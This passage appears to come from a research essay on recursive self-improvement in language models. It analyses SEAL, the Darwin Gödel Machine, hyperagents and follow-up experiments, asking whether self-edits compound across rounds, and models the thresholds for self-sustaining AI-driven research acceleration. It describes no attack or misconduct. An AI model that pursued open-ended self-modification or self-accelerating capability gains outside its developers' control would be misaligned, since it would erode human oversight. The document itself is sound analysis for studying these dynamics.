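| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and workflow | Model, request for changes, selection rule, tests | Coding score |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the code that modifies it | Model, selection rule, tests | Task scores |
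| Gödel machine | Any of its own software | Hardware | Proof of higher expected utility |

Some of the rows can be ordered by what each system can change. One system goes further than another if it can change every part the other can and at least one more. Hyperagents go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because they can also edit the procedure that decides what to change. Self-written plans go further than SEAL's passage experiment. The Gödel machine goes further than any of the others, if we imagine each of them as software running on it.

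But SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine can't be ranked against each other. SEAL changes a model's weights but not the program that trains it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the program around the model but can't change the weights. Self-written plans and SEAL's puzzle experiment can't be ranked either, because the plans control the size of the adapters and the puzzle model controls which text counts towards the loss. Ranking such pairs would require a common scale for changes as different as a new editing tool and a new learning rate, and nobody has proposed one.

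The distinction is difficult partly because "changes the weights" describes where a system stores a change, while "changes the procedure" describes what the change affects. Suppose an agent learns to write down ten specific facts when it reads a passage. SEAL would store this habit in the weights, and a hyperagent could store it as a line in a prompt. In the DeepMind project, the learning rule itself consists of the weights of a network. So we can't tell whether a system changes how it learns just from knowing that it changes its weights. Cheong and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call their experiment and ThetaEvolve complementary. ThetaEvolve trains the proposing model by a fixed strategy, and their experiment has the model search for a strategy.

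Changing a model's weights and changing the program around it might work better together. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine acknowledge that its frozen model limits it, and they suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and so update the model. They left this for future work because training such models takes so much computation. Cheong and colleagues likewise propose systems that keep changing both. Such a system would go further than either SEAL or the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though neither of those can be ranked above the other.

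A system that can change more of itself doesn't necessarily gain more, even when it is clear which system can change more. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points, while the less flexible Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.5. On the smaller set of tasks used during the search, hyperagents gained 20 points and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24. Zhang and colleagues describe the two systems as comparable in coding. Outside coding, hyperagents did far better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but when people rewrote the latter's fixed prompt to suit the new tasks, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Human effort can make up for a part that the system can't change, at least on tasks people know in advance.

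### Do degrees dodge the question?

A critic could object that "to some extent" doesn't answer the question. Yudkowsky treated recursion as a difference in kind, separate from the size of an effect. A commenter asked him whether editing the genes that build human brains would be the same class of recursion, only with a longer cycle. Yudkowsky replied that a generation with an average IQ of 140 might change society almost beyond imagining, but still wouldn't be the feedback loop he was talking about.

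Treating the question as a matter of degree could also hide a threshold. Someone who described Fermi's pile as "somewhat reactive" at every stage would have been right, but would have missed the moment when $k$ passed 1 and the chain reaction became self-sustaining.

On the view that improving the improver is a matter of degree, this threshold exists but concerns strength, $k$, not how much of itself a system can change. The contrast between EURISKO and human science suggests that the two need not increase together. Nothing in the table suggests that gains begin to sustain themselves once a system can edit some particular part. On this view, then, one cannot find the threshold by listing the parts a system can change.

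Experiments can measure reinvestment in degrees, although it may seem that a system either uses its gains to make the next ones or doesn't. They do this by freezing the part that makes the changes and seeing how much of the gain remains. In the robot task, the full hyperagent system improved from 0.060 to 0.372, but it reached only 0.213 when the original meta agent made every change. By these medians, about half of the gain needed no improvement in the meta agent. In the paper-reviewing task, the full system reached 0.710 and the frozen version stayed at 0.0, so almost the whole gain disappeared. These shares are rough because each figure is the median of only five runs and the results varied widely. The zero in the reviewing task is also partly due to a failure to produce answers in the right format.

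A plain yes would be true of both tasks but would hide the difference between them. It would also be too imprecise for SEAL. Suppose SEAL's second round kept 70% of its gain when the original model wrote the self-edits. The other 30% would then come from the model's improvement at writing them, and reporting that figure would be more useful than answering yes.

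## Whether the training rewards getting better at improving

Reinvestment means using one gain to make the next. SEAL changes a model's weights in two places, and a gain could feed back through either. The inner update trains a copy of the model on a self-edit, and the outer loop trains the model that the program keeps.

### Two feedback paths

The first path is through the outer loop. The writer trained in round one produces the candidates for round two, so whatever it has learned about writing self-edits changes the data it trains on next. If round one taught Qwen to list ten specific facts instead of two vague ones, the winners in round two come from lists of ten.

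The second path would be through the inner update. Training on a self-edit changes the copy's weights, and those same weights produce its self-edits, so the copy might now write better or worse ones than the original. SEAL doesn't measure this, because the program tests the copy on the passage, records the score and deletes the copy without having it write a self-edit.

Cheong and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their variant, which also discards the updated model. They want future systems to keep their changes and get better at making them. As they note, a self-edit in SEAL incorporates knowledge into the model, and the reward doesn't measure whether the edit makes the model better at incorporating knowledge.

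The first path exists, but a better writer isn't always a better source of candidates. Suppose copies trained on one writer's self-edits score 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and copies trained on a second writer's score 42%, with a standard deviation of 2. SEAL keeps the best of five. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 45.8% for the first writer and 44.3% for the second. The first writer is worse on average but gives the outer loop better examples to train on, because its self-edits vary more.

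SEAL does not reward variety, and imitating a few winners tends to reduce it. In Cheong and colleagues' experiment, the five plans the model proposed each round became more and more alike. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the similarity of their instructions rose from 0.79 to about 0.92, and to 0.98 in the version that showed the model its earlier plans.

### A one-step objective

SEAL's outer loop tries to raise the average reward, which depends on the weights in two ways. They determine which self-edit the model writes, and they also determine how much the model gains from training on it. For a single passage, the full gradient therefore has two terms:

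$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(SE,\tau,\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(SE,\tau,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(SE\mid C)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r(SE,\tau,\theta)\big]$$

The first term makes successful self-edits more likely. The second would change the weights so that the model gains more from the same self-edit. SEAL drops the second term by treating the reward as if it did not depend on the current weights, an approximation called a stop-gradient.

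The earlier example of a model that outputs the product $ab$ shows what this leaves out. With $b = 0$ and a step size of 0.1, one training step takes the model a fraction $0.1a^2$ of the way to its target. Raising $a$ from 1 to 1.1 increases that fraction from 10% to 12.1%. The second term would therefore push $a$ upwards, but the first term would do so only if $a$ also affected what the model writes.

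Because the stop-gradient treats rewards as fixed, each round's update also doesn't account for how the weights it produces will change the next round's rewards. Restoring the second term wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the reward would still be only the quiz score after a single inner update.

Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that the state in their reinforcement learning problem has to include the model's weights as well as the passage. Each outer update changes the weights and so moves the system into a new state. Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit an action for leading to a good state, but SEAL treats each self-edit as a separate choice with an immediate reward, which researchers call a bandit problem.

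### A toy example and its cost

Suppose Qwen writes two self-edits for the Amazon passage. Edit A is a list of facts. Edit B has fewer facts but adds a few other passages, each with a good list of implications, so a copy of Qwen that trains on it also gets practice at writing self-edits.

The copy trained on A gains 5 points on the quiz. If the program kept this copy and gave it a new passage, the copy would write a self-edit of the usual quality, worth another 5 points. The copy trained on B gains only 3 points, but its next self-edit would be worth 9. Over two rounds, B would add 12 points and A would add 10. SEAL compares only the first-round gains of 5 and 3, so it picks A and trains the writer to produce more texts like A.

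To choose B, the program would need a reward such as

$$R = r(SE_1,\tau_1,\theta) + \gamma\, r(SE_2,\tau_2,\theta'), \qquad SE_2 \sim LM_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid C_2)$$

where $r$ is now the size of the gain, $\theta'$ is the copy trained on the first self-edit, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to the second step. A scores $5 + 5\gamma$ and B scores $3 + 9\gamma$, so B wins if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. In SEAL, $\gamma$ is 0.

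To measure the second term, the program would have to keep the copy, have it write a self-edit for a new passage, train it on that self-edit and test it again. A high score might still only mean that the copy had become easier to train. To measure just how well the copy writes self-edits, the program could train the original model on $SE_2$ instead.

All this would take a lot of computing time. Zweiger and colleagues say that evaluating one self-edit takes 30–45 seconds, whereas a reward based on human preferences typically takes a single pass through a model. A round of 750 inner updates takes them about six hours on two H100 processors, or about 29 seconds per update. Adding one follow-up update for every copy would double this to about twelve hours.

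We would learn very little from one follow-up, though. A SQuAD passage has about five questions, so a single answer moves the score by 20 points, while in the toy example we need to distinguish a gain of 9 points from a gain of 5. If accuracies are near 40% and we want the standard error to be half of that difference, each self-edit needs about 1,200 questions, or 240 new passages. A round of 250 self-edits would then need 60,000 follow-up updates, which would take 20 days on the same two processors. Testing all the copies on the same passages would reduce the number of updates somewhat.

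Twenty days of computing on two processors is a good reason for a university group to use a one-step reward. It is a weaker reason for a company with a thousand of the same processors, which could finish the work in about an hour if it could be split evenly among them.

The one-step reward would be enough if the self-edits that did best on the quiz also produced the best writers. Some recent results suggest that skill at a task poorly predicts skill at improving a model. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on the same questions with answers from different teacher models. The strongest teacher scored 27.0 on the test but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. The best student scored 22.8 and learned from a teacher that scored 23.9. Reinforcement learning afterward almost closed a similar gap between two of the students.

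*RSI-Env* (2026) compares a model that improves itself with two stronger models that try to improve it. In one setting, the weaker model did better than both on tests of reasoning, factual knowledge and using a computer terminal. But it used 25 to 29 of the 30 hours allowed, while the stronger models used one to seven, so the difference may come partly from effort. Both studies compare different models, so they are only indirect evidence of which self-edits would turn one model into a better writer.

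The missing path might also have very little effect in SEAL's setting. Facts about the Amazon are unlikely to help a model write about photosynthesis, and ten passes over a short text at a high learning rate could easily make the model write worse. If so, a two-step reward on Wikipedia passages would mostly measure noise. The reward would make more sense if some of the material were about writing or learning, or if self-edits could include practice at writing self-edits, as B does.

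### Whether it matters that writer and learner share weights

The second path requires the writer and the learner to share weights. If they are separate models, training the learner can't improve the writer, however long the program keeps the learner. If they are the same model, every inner update changes a potential writer. But SEAL never uses the updated copy as a writer, so its training doesn't take advantage of this.

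In the teacher-student version that Zweiger and colleagues suggest, reinforcement learning would reward the teacher for the student's improvement. If this reward covered only a single update, it would ignore effects on later updates, as SEAL's current reward does. The first path would remain, since a better teacher would still generate the candidates for its own next round.

Sharing weights might also help by making the text suit the learner, but a writer can evidently do that without being the same model. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that, among existing methods, the more of the training data a stronger teacher wrote, the more the student tended to get worse at programming. On one benchmark, data written only by the teacher lowered the student's performance by as much as 10%. But the paper's own method, in which teacher and student write the data together, improved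 the student on all four programming datasets, even though the teacher wrote up to 78% of the text.

Up-to-date information about the student does seem to help the writer. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, compared data produced in advance with data produced during training and guided by the student's current state. For the same number of examples, the guided data produced better students across four small models and four datasets in mathematics and logic. SEAL gets some of this benefit by scoring new self-edits in every round, and a separate teacher could do the same.

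Other researchers have used separate models as writer and student, but their rewards are less informative about learning than SEAL's. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), the model that writes practice questions starts as a copy of the student, and only the writer trains. The program scores each question using the frozen student's answer and a teacher's predictions for the same text. This avoids a training run for every candidate, which is the largest part of SEAL's computation, but the score doesn't measure what the student would learn.

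In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), a teacher and a "reasoner" start from the same weights and then train separately. The teacher earns its reward by reasoning better than an earlier version of itself, regardless of the reasoner's progress. The teacher is therefore improving itself in a sense, but at reasoning rather than teaching.

### The crossed test

The teacher-student split suggests an experiment that would show where SEAL's gain comes from. One could take the model before and after reinforcement learning, use each as a writer, and use each as a learner. SEAL's main results for one passage at a time fill in two of the four cells:

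| | Untrained learner | Trained learner |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer | 39.7% | ? |
| Trained writer | ? | 47.0% |

Suppose the trained writer with the untrained learner reached 45.0%, and the untrained writer with the trained learner reached 41.0%. Better text would then account for 5.3 of the 7.3 points. Another 1.3 would come from the trained learner being easier to teach or knowing more. The remaining 0.7 would come from combining the two, which would suggest that the trained writer suits the trained learner in particular.

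That last number would be interesting because the trained writer was never scored using the learner in the right-hand column. The program tested self-edits on copies of the original model in the first round, and on copies of the model from round one in the second. The final model did not exist until the second round ended.

The results with GPT-4.1's data give a hint about the lower left cell. That data raised the untrained learner's accuracy to 46.3%, so better text alone can produce a gain nearly as large as SEAL's. This makes a large writer effect plausible, though it doesn't show that SEAL's gain arose in the same way.

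The experiment would take little compute because it needs no further reinforcement learning. With 200 test passages, the two missing cells would take 400 inner updates, or a little over three hours at SEAL's usual speed. Published results for all four cells are hard to find. The closest may be the hyperagent experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues held the meta agent fixed and tried old and new versions of it on a task that neither had seen, but that experiment concerned agents' code rather than training text.

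A small extension would test the second path directly. The program could have each copy that has just trained on self-edits write self-edits for new passages, then train the original model on what they write. SEAL would be losing useful improvements by deleting the copies if some were reliably better writers than others, but would lose nothing if they differed only by chance.

### Rewards that cover many updates

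Some newer systems keep the updated model and let it make the next change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edits those weights directly, using its own reasoning in a single conversation, with no gradient descent. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents doing long tasks in a physical or simulated setting, and repeats it "night after night". In these systems, an edit that happened to make the model better at editing would help with the next edit, but both papers emphasise gains in solving problems and completing tasks.

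Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, come closer to rewarding a model for its later updates. Their system, SCoL, takes SEAL as its starting point and gives the model a stream of 50 passages. For each passage, the model names up to ten of its own layers, the successive stages of the network, and the program trains only those. It tries ten such choices, keeps the copy that scores best, and has that copy choose the layers for the next passage. The stated objective adds up the rewards over the whole stream:

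$$\max_{\theta_0}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\theta_t)\right]$$

Each reward $r_t$ is the accuracy on the current passage, minus a penalty for anything the model has forgotten about earlier ones. The program ranks the ten choices by their immediate rewards, and the outer loop trains the starting model to favour the higher-ranked ones. A choice early in the stream therefore earns no credit for making later choices better, though in principle it could. Given edits A and B from the toy example, SCoL would also keep A, unless A caused more forgetting.

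SCoL's model practices choosing layers after its weights have already changed many times, which SEAL's writer never does. But it doesn't write the training text. A frozen model already trained with SEAL wrote the implications in advance, and every method in the comparison used them. Wang and colleagues also found that training the model to imitate its winning attempts, as SEAL does, soon led it to repeat a few lists of layers. They switched to a method that stops widening the gap between a better and a worse choice once that gap reaches a set size.

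Examples of training that uses rewards over a long series of updates are easier to find where the teacher or editor is a separate network. In *Learning to Teach* (2018), a teacher model can choose the data for a student's entire training run, and it learns from the rewards it collects during that run. It can then teach new students. *HiEdit* (2026) describes a more recent method by Li and colleagues (2025), in which a network computes the weight changes for a long series of factual corrections to a language model. The network is trained on the rewards from the whole series, so an early change that makes later corrections harder counts against it.

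Such a network learns to leave the language model in a good state for later edits, but its edits never change the network itself. In SCoL, each update does change the model that makes the next choice, but the training doesn't reward choices for that effect. Rewarding a model for getting better at improving would require both. Each self-edit would change the model that writes the later ones, and its score would include how well those later self-edits work.

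## Whether the gains compound over repeated rounds

After two rounds of reinforcement learning, Qwen learned slightly more from its own training text than from GPT-4.1's. Zweiger and colleagues report that later rounds brought diminishing returns. They think the model quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts, which are easy to learn. They also report the accuracy after each of the first two rounds for five prompts, and the gains vary a great deal.

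| Prompt | Before training | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7% | 4.0 | 3.3 | 47.0% |
| Long list | 49.3% | 3.1 | −0.6 | 51.8% |
| Very long list | 45.0% | 6.5 | 0.6 | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage | 49.4% | 5.9 | 0.3 | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 48.7% |

On average, the first round added 5.0 points and the second added 1.9, or 38% as much. If every later gain were also 38% of the one before, the total gain would be about 8 points, of which 6.9 came from the first two rounds.

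The average doesn't show how much the prompts differed, though. The two that started lowest kept improving at nearly the same rate or slightly faster, while the other three almost stopped. The figures are also noisy, since a score near 45% on 974 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. For the list of implications, the second gain is 0.83 times the first, but if the score after round one were off by 1.5 points, the true ratio could be 0.33 or 1.92, depending on the direction of the error. We therefore can't tell from two rounds of one experiment whether SEAL's $k$ is above or below 1.

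### When the updates accumulate

SEAL's outer loop deletes each updated copy of the model, so training on one passage can't interfere with the next. A system that kept learning in use would have to keep its updates. When Zweiger and colleagues kept the updates from eight passages in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. Each result has a standard error of about 2 to 4 points, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain.

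Forgetting can stop the total from growing even if every update works as well as the first. Suppose each update teaches the model the answers to two questions and erases 10% of what earlier updates taught. If $K_n$ is the number of answers it has retained after $n$ updates, then

$$K_{n+1} = 0.9\,K_n + 2$$

and the total can never exceed 20. At that point each update erases two answers and adds two. Halving the rate of forgetting would double the limit. In SEAL, however, the reward covers only the current passage, so the writer has no incentive to produce text that preserves older knowledge.

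In the same test, the model's score on each new passage, measured just after training on it, could also show whether repeated updates make the model a better or worse learner. The MIT group discusses only the scores on earlier passages.

### Four rounds with a newer model

Cheong and colleagues ran the outer loop for four rounds on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They used the same 50 training passages in every round and tested each version of the model on 200 others. Two of their four conditions kept SEAL's fixed prompts, one asking for implications and the other for rewritten passages. In the other two, the model wrote its own plans, which covered both the instruction and the training settings. In one of these conditions, they also showed it an archive of the two best and two worst earlier plans. In each round, they tested 750 self-edits and then trained the model on two winners per passage.

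The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 200 test passages. For most entries, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points.

| Rounds completed | Implications | Rewrite | Own plans | Own plans, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

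The gains don't keep growing in any of these columns. With the implications prompt, the model gained 6 points in the first round and about 1 point over the next three. With its own plans and no archive, its score barely changed.

Most surprisingly, training with the rewriting prompt lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. In every round, the program picked out the best rewritten passages and trained the model to produce more like them, yet the average rewrite got worse. Accuracy also fell on the 50 training passages, from 49.6% to 43.3%, so the model was not simply becoming too specialised in those passages.

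In the archive condition, much of the rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is recovery from a bad start rather than compounding. The first plan used a learning rate 50% higher than SEAL's and 15 passes through the data instead of 10, which badly damaged the copies. Each test score in this condition also depends on a single plan, which the model applied to all 200 passages, and the confidence intervals don't account for variation between plans. On the training passages, where each round used five plans, accuracy started at 18.5%, reached 40.1% after two rounds and then fell to 36.3%.

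People also contributed to the recovery. Cheong and colleagues had filled the archive with prompts from the SEAL paper before the first round, and the model's later plans combined the two best prompts by asking for paraphrases followed by implications. None of the model's own plans scored well enough to replace either prompt.

Accuracy fell from 45.1% after two rounds to 36.5% after four, although the plan hardly changed. The instruction was the same word for word, and the settings differed only in how many examples the program averaged before each change to the weights. Unless that difference had a large effect, the model had become worse at following its own instruction or at learning from the data it wrote.

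### How the loop uses up its variety

By the end of the archive condition, the model was proposing nearly the same instruction five times over, with identical settings.

Cheong and colleagues blame the way the program picks examples for the model to imitate. Suppose one of five plans works slightly better than the rest and is among the top two for 40 of the 50 passages. It then supplies 40 of the 100 plans that the model trains on, and in the next round most of the new plans resemble it. The archive made this worse because its four entries never changed after the first round, so the model saw the same examples each time, along with advice to keep its settings close to those of the best ones. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding plans for being different as well as good.

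This loss of variety limits the total gain from repeated rounds, because selection only helps when candidates differ. If the scores of five candidates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best is on average 5.8 points above the mean. Suppose each round of training raises the model's average to the level of the best candidate but halves the standard deviation. The second round then adds 2.9 points, the third adds 1.45, and all the rounds together add at most 11.6, even though imitation works perfectly in every round.

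The rewriting prompt may have failed for a different reason. A longer rewrite can include more of the passage's facts, but it also has more chances to get one wrong. Cheong and colleagues suspect that selection favoured short, safe rewrites, gradually teaching the model to leave things out. The rewrites did become shorter over the rounds, whereas the lists of implications became longer and accuracy with them did not fall. But when the model wrote its own plans without an archive, the length of its text had little to do with accuracy, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

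It also depends on whether the training data includes the original passage. Cheong and colleagues left the passage out to test the model's own text alone, so if a rewrite omits a date, the copy never trains on it. In SEAL, the copy also trains on the passage, which contains the date. This could be why the same prompt gained 6.2 points over two rounds in SEAL and lost 4.7 in Cheong and colleagues' experiment.

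The experiment also differed from SEAL in other ways. Qwen3-8B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning, whereas SEAL's Qwen2.5-7B had only been trained to predict text. The training settings for the fixed prompts came from SEAL and may not suit the newer model. The program kept two winners per passage instead of one. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers instead of GPT-4.1, with shorter instructions. A stricter or more lenient marker could raise or lower all the scores in a column, but it is unlikely to explain a steady fall within one, because the marker stayed the same.

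The experiment refutes the idea that a loop of this kind must at least hold its gains because it trains the model only on its best outputs, but it doesn't show that SEAL itself would get worse after four rounds. The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the rewriting condition with the passage restored.

### Why the curve doesn't reveal $k$

If Cheong and colleagues had found steadily rising scores, that would not have shown that $k$ was 1 or more. Suppose that people's questions and a fixed amount of computing add 3 points in every round, whichever writer the round starts with. Suppose also that 40% of each round's gain returns as extra gain in the next. If $g_n$ is the gain in round $n$, then

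$$g_{n+1} = 3 + 0.4\,g_n$$

The gains are 3, 4.2 and 4.68 points, approaching 5. They grow in every round even though $k$ is only 0.4. If the outside help stopped once the gain had reached 5, the next gains would be 2, 0.8 and 0.32 points, and improvement would soon end.

SEAL receives this sort of help in every round: passages, human-written questions and about six hours of computing. So even if the slight increase from 5.5 to 5.9 points with the question-and-answer prompt isn't noise, it is consistent with a weak loop.

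A plateau is just as ambiguous. A training method with no feedback might close 60% of the remaining distance to some ceiling in each round. If the ceiling is 8.33 points above the starting score, the gains are 5, 2 and 0.8. A loop with a first gain of 5, a $k$ of 0.4 and no ceiling produces the same gains. More rounds and better statistics would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same curve.

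The difficulty of the questions does not limit SEAL's gains, since the model can answer them when it sees the passage. There may be a limit to how much a short fine-tuning run can teach, and three of the five prompts did level off fairly close together, between 51.8% and 55.6%. But the main prompt reached only 47.0% after two rounds with the same fine-tuning procedure, so its gains slowed before it reached any such limit.

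Dividing each improvement by the share of questions the model was still getting wrong helps a little. Cheong and colleagues record this as a "normalized gain". A rise from 40% to 50% is a normalized gain of 10/60, or 0.17, while a smaller rise from 80% to 85% counts for more, at 5/20, or 0.25. However, the formula uses a ceiling of 100%, which may be far too high for facts that a model has to learn from one short text.

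### The limits of judging one's own work

When a model trains on outputs it has scored itself, or on the answer it gives most often, its ability to judge answers limits how much it can improve. Zweiger and colleagues credit *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) with the observation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, which makes this kind of self-training plausible. Huang and colleagues call the underlying mechanism "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025).

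Suppose a model's most common answer is correct for 60 questions out of 100. It answers those 60 correctly 70% of the time and the other 40 correctly 20% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Sharpening the model until it always gives its most common answer raises accuracy to 60%, because it then gets the 60 right every time and the other 40 wrong every time. Further rounds change nothing, because its answers no longer vary.

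SEAL doesn't have this ceiling because its reference answers come from outside the model. A copy that confidently names the wrong tribe scores no better than one that is unsure. Each round supplies little outside information, though. Choosing one of five self-edits conveys at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, so 50 passages supply at most about 116 bits. But each new set of passages adds more, so the model's existing judgement does not limit the total.

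A milder version of the problem remains because the outer loop can only reinforce text that the writer produces. If the writer would produce an excellent self-edit for a passage once in a thousand attempts, the chance that one appears among five samples is about 0.5%. Earlier rounds could make such self-edits more common by moving the writer's style towards them, which is how SEAL's gains might compound. But the loss of variety in Cheong and colleagues' experiment suggests that earlier rounds could also make them rarer.

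### Restarting from different writers

Testing whether the gains compound requires comparing how well different writers improve, as well as how well they write. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) says a system shows positive "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work to make another improvement of similar size, or can make a bigger one with the same resources and task information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems.

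One could test for compounding in SEAL by saving the writer after zero, one, two and four rounds. Each saved writer would get one more round on an unfamiliar kind of text, such as repair manuals, with new questions and the same amount of compute. One would then compare how much each writer improves in that extra round, measured on other manuals.

If all four gained 4 points, the earlier rounds would have produced better writers but not better improvers. If the gains were 4, 5, 6 and 8 points, each round would have made the next more productive, and SEAL would meet Sunehag's definition at least over that range. If they were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the loop might be losing its effect, or the better writers might have less room to improve. To check whether there was less room, people or a much stronger model could write the best training text they can for the same manuals. If copies trained on that text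 scored far higher, there was still room to improve, and the falling gains would suggest that the loop was weak.

A fair comparison would fix the total number of training steps, because longer self-edits lead to more training. When Qwen's list for the Amazon passage grew from two statements to ten, the number of training steps, with the passage included, grew from about 30 to 110. Some of SEAL's improvement could therefore be what Sunehag calls "grind", success that takes a lot of work, rather than "grasp", the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work and information. If the total were fixed, a model that writes long self-edits would have to use fewer samples or fewer passes.

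Estimating $k$ itself also requires the earlier test, which runs the second round with the original writer's self-edits. Suppose the first round gained 3 points, and the second gained 4.2 with the trained writer's self-edits but 3 with the original writer's. Then 1.2 points of the second gain depended on the first gain, and $k$ would be 1.2/3, or 0.4.

The main obstacle is noise. Comparing the gains of two writers involves four scores. With 200 test passages, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, judging by Cheong and colleagues' intervals, so the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 3. Detecting a difference of 1.2 points with any confidence would take around 5,500 passages and 22,000 inner updates, or about a week on SEAL's two processors. Testing both writers on the same passages would reduce the work, but repeating the training to average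 out its randomness would increase it. A well-equipped laboratory could easily run the experiment.

### Feedback in AI research as a whole

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether gains compound in a much larger loop, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems. It considers whether progress could keep accelerating without any increase in researchers or computing power.

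Their basic model has two main quantities, algorithmic efficiency ($A$) and the capabilities of AI systems ($C$). Algorithmic efficiency is high if developers need little computing power to train a model to a given level, and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves. Better algorithms produce more capable systems, which help researchers find further improvements. Past progress also affects future progress directly, for instance by using up the easy ideas.

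Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. To get the strength of a chain of links, they multiply the elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Suppose the direct effect of past progress is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up research by 0.8%. Adding the direct effect to the loop through AI capabilities gives $0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Because this total is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If AI systems became more useful to researchers, so that a 1% rise in capabilities sped up research by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

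This threshold is stricter than $k = 1$. If every gain leads to another of the same size, $k$ is 1 and the loop never stops, but its percentage growth rate falls as the total rises, so Cunningham and colleagues would not call it self-sustaining acceleration.

Researchers roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, makes AI research and development at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. But they also see signs that the effect is growing, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

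Their estimate is only weak evidence about SEAL, because the two feedback loops work differently. For SEAL's gains to compound, better training text for Wikipedia passages has to lead to still better training text. In AI research, people and AI systems write code, choose experiments and develop new methods, and shortages of computing power, data or human judgement can hold them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that improving one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research.

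A method like SEAL could still contribute to the larger loop. If it let developers train equally capable models with 10% less computing power, algorithmic efficiency would rise by 11%. That would be a single step in the larger loop, even if SEAL's own feedback were weak. The larger loop could also continue after SEAL's gains levelled off, because researchers, or AI systems working with them, could change the parts that SEAL leaves fixed.
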